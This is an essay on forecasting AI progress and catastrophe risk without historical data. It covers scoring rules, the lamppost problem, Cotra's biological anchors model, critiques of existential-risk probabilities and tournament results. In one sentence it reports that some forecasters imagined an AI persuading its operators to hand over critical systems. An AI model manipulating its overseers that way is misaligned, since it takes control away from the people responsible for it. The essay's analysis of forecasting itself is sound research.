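# Forecasting AI without hard historical data, and the pull towards what can be measured

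## What it means to forecast without hard data, and what the lamppost problem is

Some forecasts rest on a long record of similar events, and others on little more than the judgment of the people who make them. An insurer can use police reports and old claims to predict how many drivers in a city will crash next year, and will seldom be far out. Anyone estimating the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 has no record of past AI catastrophes to use, so they have to weigh arguments and indirect evidence and then settle on a number.

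Suppose the city has 400,000 drivers and about 8,000 of them crashed in each of the last ten years. Those ten years are hard historical data, meaning a record of enough similar past cases to estimate how often an outcome occurs. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one are the reference class, in this case the city's drivers in earlier years. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs within that class, which is about 2% a year. The forecast range is how far ahead the forecast looks, here one year. The insurer forecasts 8,000, or perhaps slightly fewer because the council has just lowered the speed limit.

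*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) sorts forecasting techniques into two broad classes, statistical and judgmental. The most common statistical technique is to extend a past trend. In judgmental forecasting, a person or group weighs evidence instead of running a statistical model on past data. Researchers collect judgmental forecasts through interviews and surveys, prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs), tournaments scored for accuracy, and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds.

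Most forecasts mix historical data with judgment, because somebody has to choose the reference class. A 19-year-old who drives a delivery van at night could be classed with all drivers, teenage drivers or night couriers. Each class has its own base rate, and the records alone don't settle which to use. The problem is much worse for AI, which has no close reference class that most informed people would accept. A forecaster could count past technologies that people feared would end in disaster, or past encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, and the two counts might give very different base rates.

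Many questions fall somewhere in between. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, including how likely particular nations were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Some states had done so before, so there was a short historical record. Tetlock and his colleagues wanted questions that were neither impossible, like naming the American president 25 years ahead, nor obvious, like whether Pakistan was a greater proliferation risk than Ireland. They therefore chose variables that change in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. Data get gradually scarcer from car crashes to nuclear proliferation to AI catastrophe, and there is no obvious point at which forecasting becomes guessing.

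A forecast's range matters as well as its data. A forecast of ten years or more counts as long-range, and the total probability of a risk that recurs each year depends heavily on the range. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening every year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, the same yearly risk compounds to about 52%, and a yearly risk of 0.1% to about 7%. Forecasters can easily make the mistake of using the yearly figure for the whole period, which gives an estimate that is far too low.

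### How to score a forecast

No outcome can prove a forecast of 90% wrong, so a single forecast shows very little about the forecaster, and scoring her requires many. The best-known scoring method comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a rule that gave weather forecasters no reason to state something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in the form most people now use, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

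Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and the same 90% forecast scores 0.02 or 1.62. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which form each one uses. On Brier's scale, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

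The gap is squared so that a forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score when she states what she believes. Suppose she believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, she expects 0.25, and if she says 100%, 0.30. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* expects *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her choice of *q* doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. A plausible alternative, using the gap without squaring it, lacks this property. The same forecaster would then expect 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

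The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery also review, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened, usually with the sign flipped so that lower is again better. With natural logarithms, a 90% forecast scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. If an event occurs after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores 1 on the Brier score and infinity on the logarithmic one. The choice of score therefore matters for questions about catastrophe, where one careful person's number may be a hundred times another's.

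A single average score doesn't separate two different abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about three quarters of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 75% likely occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Kolassa works through an example of a Brier score with 64 forecasts, of which 30 came true.

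| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Calibration is good in the middle of the table and poor at the ends, where things called impossible happened a quarter of the time. Discrimination is fair: the average probability was 63% for the events that happened and 35% for those that did not. Kolassa's Brier score for the set is 0.199, and he splits it into parts. The outcomes themselves were uncertain enough that a forecaster who said 47% every time, which is the overall frequency, would have scored 0.249. Sorting the events into likelier and less likely groups took 0.061 off that, and the miscalibration put 0.012 back. The forecaster who always says 47% is perfectly calibrated on these questions and has no discrimination at all,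 which is why calibration alone is a weak credential. (On the logarithmic score the forecaster in the table does infinitely badly, thanks to the two events in the top row.)

All of this measures accuracy on the questions that somebody chose to ask. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a better decision. In the group's example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but almost useless. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions mix up how good the forecasters were with how predictable the events were. A forecaster, or a whole field, can therefore improve its average score by moving to easier questions.

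### The drunk under the streetlight

An old joke illustrates this kind of move. A policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes without success, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The drunk says he dropped them in the park, but he is searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

The earliest printed version of the lamppost joke that O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, had found is from the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. A man on his hands and knees in Copley Square tells a police officer that he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue, but is searching in the square because the light is better there. The *Joke* thread, on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, also includes a 1932 version about a five-dollar bill. Nobody is drunk in either version. The first version in the thread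 to include a drunk, a policeman and a lamppost is from a 1945 joke dictionary.

Many people believe the story is far older, because it is also told about Nasreddin, the wise fool of Turkish, Persian and Central Asian folklore. He loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the courtyard, where he can see better. The Nasreddin version may well be the older one, but these sources do not prove it. The character is certainly old, though that does not show that this story is. Muslim Heritage's *Mulla Nasruddin Khodja a Major Character of Muslim Satiric Literature* dates the earliest written Nasreddin story to 1480, and according to the Library of Congress (2018) the tales of his Arab counterpart Juha go back to the 9th century. O'Toole quotes the lost ring story from a 1989 book. Marzolph (1995), in *Molla Nasr al-Din in Persia*, describes how anecdotes passed between the two fools until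 people could no longer tell them apart, and he lists ten Juha stories that a Persian satirist wrote down in the 14th century, none of which is the lost ring.

The lamppost problem, or streetlight effect, is the habit of studying what is easy to measure instead of what matters. The joke about this habit had entered the methodology of the social sciences by 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called it the principle of the drunkard's search and complained that it spoiled much work in behavioural science. *Origins of the lamppost joke* (John Q, 2007) remarks that economists have since become a favourite target of the joke.

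In a forecast, the target is the outcome the forecaster cares about, such as loss of human control over AI systems or a large change in the economy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. Proxies are common, and most do no harm. Even the crash question uses one, since the insurer counts only reported crashes and some drivers settle minor ones privately.

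A proxy is useful to the extent that it moves with its target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall a case in which the two were almost the same. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess ratings measure who wins at chess almost directly. Most earlier forecasts about AI had a much vaguer target, either machine intelligence in general or "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, machines that can do the work that people do). Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no metric existed for progress towards anything so ambitious. A forecaster with that target has to plot something else and rely on judgment to argue that it bears on the target.

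The drunk isn't necessarily a fool. If the park is pitch dark and he has no torch, searching there may be as useless as searching under the lamp. How foolish he is depends on how well someone can find keys by feel. The equivalent question in forecasting is how much unaided judgment is worth.

### Where the two questions meet

A government office that accepted only forecasts backed by hard historical data would get good numbers on road crashes and rainfall, and perhaps on next year's benchmark scores. It would get nothing on whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and after a few years its staff might come to treat that question as minor, although nobody had examined it. The rule was meant to keep out bad forecasts, but it also confines the office to questions that already have data, which is the lamppost problem.

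An office that accepts every forecast will have some it can't score for decades, such as the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. That forecast may never be scored, because the catastrophe might leave nobody to do it. Until the century ends, the office can't use the Brier score on that question to tell a careful analyst from someone who is confident without good reason. It can compare how both did on questions that have already resolved, but those will mostly have shorter time horizons and more historical data, and skill at them may not carry over to long-range questions with little data.

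Researchers who test judgment face the same constraint. Tetlock and colleagues chose national borders and nuclear status partly because they change neither too rarely nor too often to score, and they had to wait until 2022 to score the 25-year forecasts they collected in 1997. They also collected 50- and 100-year forecasts of nuclear war in 1997, and the last of those can't be scored until 2097. They describe two schools of thought about long-range forecasting. Radical Skeptics expect it to become futile quickly as the range grows. Moderate Meliorists expect pockets of predictability, where people with the right knowledge keep some advantage over chance and over other people. The meliorists accept that accuracy tends to fall as the range grows, so the two schools disagree about how fast it falls and on which subjects.

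## How forecasters reach a probability without a close precedent

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can defend the number by pointing to how often similar things have happened, deriving it from a theory of how the catastrophe would come about, or asking sceptics to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call these inductive, deductive and subjective probability estimation. They argue that all three fail for existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean human extinction. They object to governments relying on such numbers, but not to the forecasts as an academic exercise.

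### Counting similar cases

Induction uses a record of past cases to calculate a base rate. It works well when the process that produced the past cases will also produce the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a car insurer's risk estimates might vary by 20% depending on the past data it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. With political events, forecasters have far more choice about which past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and look up how often those happen.

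Tetlock thinks this sort of reasoning helps even with surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union. He helped run the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a series of forecasting tournaments held by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case. The hope is that starting from a few imperfect base rates will lead to smaller errors than starting from the story in the news.

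People have also proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which account for most of the uncertainty. They accept that every reference class is imperfect, but argue that human extinction from AI is much further from its nearest precedent than a Greek exit from the euro was.

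A large record of past events doesn't necessarily give a reliable probability for an event far larger than any in it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which means that each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks rarer by the same factor. If the pattern held all the way up to the world's population, the chance of a terrorist attack causing human extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the pattern would have to hold for another seven. The exponent, which determines how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths rise, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference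 alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

The same method gives a respectable estimate for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can infer how often large ones occur. Using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions, researchers can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas terrorists change their tactics, as do the companies and governments that will decide how people build and use AI. Even the asteroid estimate is incomplete, as titotal points out, because nobody has data on whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid that was on its way.

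### Calculating from a theory

A forecaster with a good enough theory can estimate a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. If nothing distinguishes the busts, the chance that any two of them include the one with the jewel is one third, and a record of earlier jewel thefts would not improve that estimate. This kind of deduction derives a probability from a model of how an event comes about, so it is unreliable when the model leaves out something important.

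Nobody has a theory like that for AI catastrophe. The best-known partial one is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She used it to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that can automate enough of science and technology to transform the world. According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Even a perfect forecast of the date would leave open whether people would keep control of the system once they had it.

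Cotra starts from the human brain because it is the one known example of general intelligence. She assumes that a transformative AI would need to do about as much computation per second as a brain does. She measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

The next step is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. During training, an AI model attempts a task an enormous number of times and adjusts itself after each attempt, so the computation depends on the size of the model, the number of attempts and the length of each one. If the system can learn from attempts lasting seconds, the central estimate is about 10^32 FLOP. If each attempt has to last years, as it might for learning to run a research project, the estimate is about 10^37 FLOP. Cotra also used some stranger anchors, such as the computation done by the brains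 of all animals over the whole of evolution. She put 90% of her probability on all the anchors together and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low.

She then asked when a developer could afford it. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Each year, companies spend more, chips get cheaper, and researchers find algorithms that get the same result from less computation. Multiplying these three gains gives the growth in what forecasters call effective compute. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the training requirement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes compute in this framework as a proxy for the much harder question of when transformative AI will come.

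### How one input moves the date

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, reviews the model using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she assumed would improve by 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%.

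A simplified version of the model shows how much that matters. Suppose the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used, and growth is constant from 2020. Before counting algorithmic progress, computation then grows about 2.8-fold a year on Cotra's inputs (3.6 divided by 1.3) and 3.6-fold on the measured ones.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed | Date |
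|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with the algorithmic trend she started from | 2.8× | 1.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with measured algorithmic progress | 2.8× | 3.0× | 13 | 2033 |
| All measured | 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median of 2052 comes from spreading probability over many possible requirements, so the dates in these rows matter less than the differences between them. Correcting the figure for algorithms alone brings the date forward by nine years, and correcting the rest as well brings it forward by only one more.

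At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the forecast date by less than two years, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year. The training requirement still looks like the less certain input, and critics made fun of the evolutionary anchor.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019 each needed to match the performance of the 2012 system. The requirement halved about every 16 months, which is the 1.7-fold yearly gain in the table. Cotra thought that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would probably overstate progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate. That adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong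 direction. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold with the task, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives a date of 2030 when run with Crox's corrected inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this as a partial vindication, because 2030 fits what many people in the field now expect. This is fairly weak support, since people in the field may expect an early date partly because of models like this one. The corrected inputs come from measurement, but the claim that a given amount of compute is enough for transformative AI remains untested.

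### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's answer

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks that better inputs would not fix the method of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. His example is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Moravec concluded that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

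Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people understand about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of understanding. A forecaster can read the first off a graph, but the second is much harder to quantify, and almost nothing is known about the third. Ignorance of any one of them would ruin the forecast. He also doubts that the brain tells us much about the third, because evolution is an inefficient design process and someone who really understood intelligence could build it with far less computation.

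Cotra's calculation has since held up better than this argument would suggest, although not entirely. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to AI to make it irrelevant, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that none had done so by 2026. Most progress had come from more computation, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also expected AI to come sooner than her median, and the input she got wrong was the one closest to his second factor, the growth of knowledge.

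Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms. He thinks that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one gigantic training run of the kind Cotra describes, and that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle. Climate modellers try to include every major factor that affects the temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out obviously important factors. He values the model for showing which dates would be surprising.

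| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky gives a high probability by 2060 because, on Cotra's projections, developers will by then be able to afford almost any training run that anyone has thought necessary, and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. This is a good answer to the complaint that the model can't give an exact year, but the bounds still depend on the inputs. With constant growth from 2020, a run of 10^37 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2045 at Cotra's rate and about 2034 at the measured one. Faster growth supports the high probability by 2060 but undermines the 50% ceiling for 2036. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report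 drafted mainly by language models under human direction, put the central estimates of current compute-based models in the 2030s. Someone who used Karnofsky's bounds to rule out early dates would have been overconfident, at least by the standards of these later models.

### Asking people for a number

Karnofsky's last step is a judgment. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he translates that feeling into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. In this method, called subjective probability estimation, the forecaster reduces everything she knows, including loose analogies and partial theories, to one number. The method fails when nobody else can retrace how she got there. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective estimate needs an inductive or deductive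 basis like any other, and that the method only lets forecasters leave that basis unexplained.

Splitting a judgment into stages makes it easier to inspect but can introduce errors. titotal gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives 1.6% overall. His mistake was probably to treat the stages as too independent. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the fourth should rise. If Trump's chance of surviving each stage, given that he had survived the earlier ones, had been 80%, the result would have been 26%. Many estimates of AI catastrophe also multiply a chain of probabilities, but forecasters can't check them against repeated outcomes, as they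 can with presidential elections every four years.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to do this more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in 2022, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, where most questions were settled within about a year. Over several months, they gave probabilities for various catastrophes, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

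Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if careful work brings everyone closer to the truth, a forecaster's best guess about other people's careful answers is her own careful answer. In some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The organisers also offered money for persuading others.

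Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring works for forecasting human extinction from AI. If there is little evidence to find, extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Now that the institute has published the medians, participants in future tournaments could score well by staying close to them.

These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

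| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts differ even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one, so knowing that an estimate comes from an AI expert is little help in predicting what it will be. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models behind them, especially on what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades its human operators to hand over critical systems. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

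Another result casts doubt on how much such numbers mean to the people who give them. titotal quotes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower, although nothing about AI had changed between the two questions. The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show which mattered. The respondents were also members of the public, and superforecasters may well be harder to sway.

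The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Someone who thinks societies usually adapt to new technology in time will interpret a new AI result differently from someone who thinks societies have mostly been lucky. The two sides could have agreed on evidence to settle a dispute about particular facts, such as how fast AI systems were improving, but more evidence about AI may narrow a gap in worldview only slowly.

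### Numbers against words

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that subjective probabilities of AI extinction are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Defenders of forecasting reply that without numbers, people would express the same feelings in words, which are vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. This wording leaves open how small a negligible risk is and how large the increase would be.

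Good evidence shows that probability words are vague. Mellers and colleagues cite a study in which people translated such words into percentages, and for "possible" the middle half of the answers covered a range of up to 43 percentage points. The meaning also depends on the subject. To most people, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds more likely than "a good chance" of rain. The best-known case of harm from this vagueness may be the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The US military chiefs thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

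The defenders also argue that changes in a probability are informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users collectively put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspaper articles in those months said that an invasion probably would or wouldn't happen, and a reader would have struggled to combine them into a trend. A similar series for AI extinction could show how much a new event had worried people. But the survey of graduates shows that an estimate can move enormously without any news, so the series would be informative only if the question, the format and the kind of people answering stayed the same.

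Numbers also let people check estimates against one another. Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times her original estimate. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying". However, estimates can be consistent and still be far from the truth.

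### What rounding costs

Researchers can test whether the extra precision contains any information, at least for questions that resolve. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project on 380 questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category and recalculated the Brier scores. If the extra precision had contained no information, rounding would not have made the scores worse, and it might have improved them by pulling overconfident forecasts back from the extremes.

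Two categories correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to the scales of defined terms that US intelligence agencies use. This is how much worse the average Brier score became, with the median change in brackets:

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
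| Two | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (141.7%) |
| Three | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven, equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven, official 2015 widths | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to the lower of two categories makes it 25%, which scores 0.0625. That is 156 times worse, even though neither forecast is very bad. The medians are therefore a better guide, and they still show a substantial loss of accuracy from the coarser scales.

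The results support the defenders of numerical probabilities against anyone who prefers phrases like "we judge" or "a fair chance". The case for exact percentages over a well-designed scale of seven defined terms is much weaker, because using the scale worsened the typical forecaster's score by only about 1%. If anything, the study understates the harm done by words, because it assumes that everyone who hears a term will think of the middle of its category, which Kennedy did not do.

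This is difficult to apply to AI extinction. The forecasters answered an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts that look several years ahead. The benefit held across the shorter and longer ranges in the data, but even the longer ones were far shorter than 75 years. Many of the volunteers' questions also resolved soon after they answered. They could therefore find out where they had gone wrong, but nobody has had that kind of practice with extinction.

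Probabilities this small are also hard to distinguish and to check. On the scale of seven equal categories, the lowest term, "remote", covers everything from 0% to 14%. Every figure in the tournament's table falls in that range, from the superforecasters' near-zero to the experts' 12%, so an official using the scale would report that the two groups agreed. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding most forecasters' estimates in this range made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Rounding did make superforecasters less accurate there, by a median of 32%, which is some evidence that their small probabilities are informative. But the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 categories over the whole scale, each about nine points wide, and the gap between 0.38% and 3% is less than three points. The true number of categories may be higher, because Friedman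 and colleagues' method is deliberately conservative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for risks this rare, no realistic track record could show who was overestimating.

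## Whether skill at forecasting rare and distant events can be tested

A forecaster who has neither a base rate nor a theory can still appeal to her track record. Most people who trust a weather forecaster couldn't follow her reasoning, but they know she is usually right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records are invaluable in geopolitics, but they give three reasons why track records can't identify the best forecasters of human extinction from AI.

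Skill at forecasting rare and distant events is hard to test for three reasons. First, no past event is similar enough to the one being forecast. An excellent record on elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year. Second, very few events with a true probability of one in a million ever happen, so we learn little from the record of a forecaster who gives them all a 1% chance. Third, it takes a long time to find out whether a forecast of a distant event was right.

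A question can have one of these problems without the others. A particular volcano is unlikely to erupt this year, but there are many volcanoes to study, and we will know by the end of December whether it erupted. Japan's population in 2060 won't be known for decades, but demographers have plenty of similar cases to learn from. The question of extinction from AI has all three problems.

### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

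Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that rarity alone makes forecasting skill hard to test. Forecasters F and G each forecast a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

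G is at a disadvantage only on the 1% of events whose true probability *p* is below his floor, ε = 0.01. On each of those, forecasting 1% instead of *p* worsens his expected Brier score by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all his questions, the difference is ε³/3, or about 0.00000033. For the logarithmic score, it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Random variation in the scores is far larger than either figure. The variance of F's score across questions is about 0.039 for the Brier score and 0.25 for the logarithmic one. If *v* is that variance and *d* is G's disadvantage, F needs about 5.4*v*/*d*² questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. The essay's footnote uses a variance of about 0.1 for both scores and ignores constant factors, which gives 1/ε⁶ questions for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic one. Its Brier figure is about right, but its logarithmic figure is about 20 times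 too low.

However, these numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. Most of the luck then comes from ordinary events, such as a toss-up election that goes one forecaster's way. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them and get identical scores on those, so that luck cancels out.

| Score | G's average disadvantage | Questions needed, different sets | Questions needed, same set |
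|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00000033 | About 2 trillion | Roughly 100,000 |
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | About 2 billion | Roughly 100,000 |

Even in the last column, only about 1,000 of the 100,000 questions make any difference. They are easy to find because they are the ones to which G answered 1%. G expects about ten of those 1,000 events to happen and F expects about five, so a judge could ignore the other 99,000 questions and count how many of the 1,000 events happen.

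A thousand questions about rare events is still a lot, given that the Good Judgment Project's study of rounding covered 380 questions in total, and few of those can have been about rare events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the tournament's organisers deliberately chose questions that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. Existing records therefore provide very little evidence about whether forecasters overestimate the chances of rare events, partly because of how people have chosen the questions.

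### Three hundred events that do not happen

A simpler test needs neither a second forecaster nor a scoring rule. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% had been right every time, the chance of that would have been 0.99^300, or about 5%. That is fairly good evidence that her estimates were too high on average. The number of events needed for equally strong evidence depends on the estimate:

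| Estimate for each event | Number of events, none of which happens |
|---|---|
| 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 787 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The test is good at catching gross exaggeration but much worse at catching small errors. If the true chance of each event is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% will almost certainly fail. If the true chance is 0.5%, at least one of the 300 events will probably happen, and she will pass. Underestimates can show up sooner. If she had said one in a million for all 300 events and a single one happened, she would have given that result a chance of about 0.03%.

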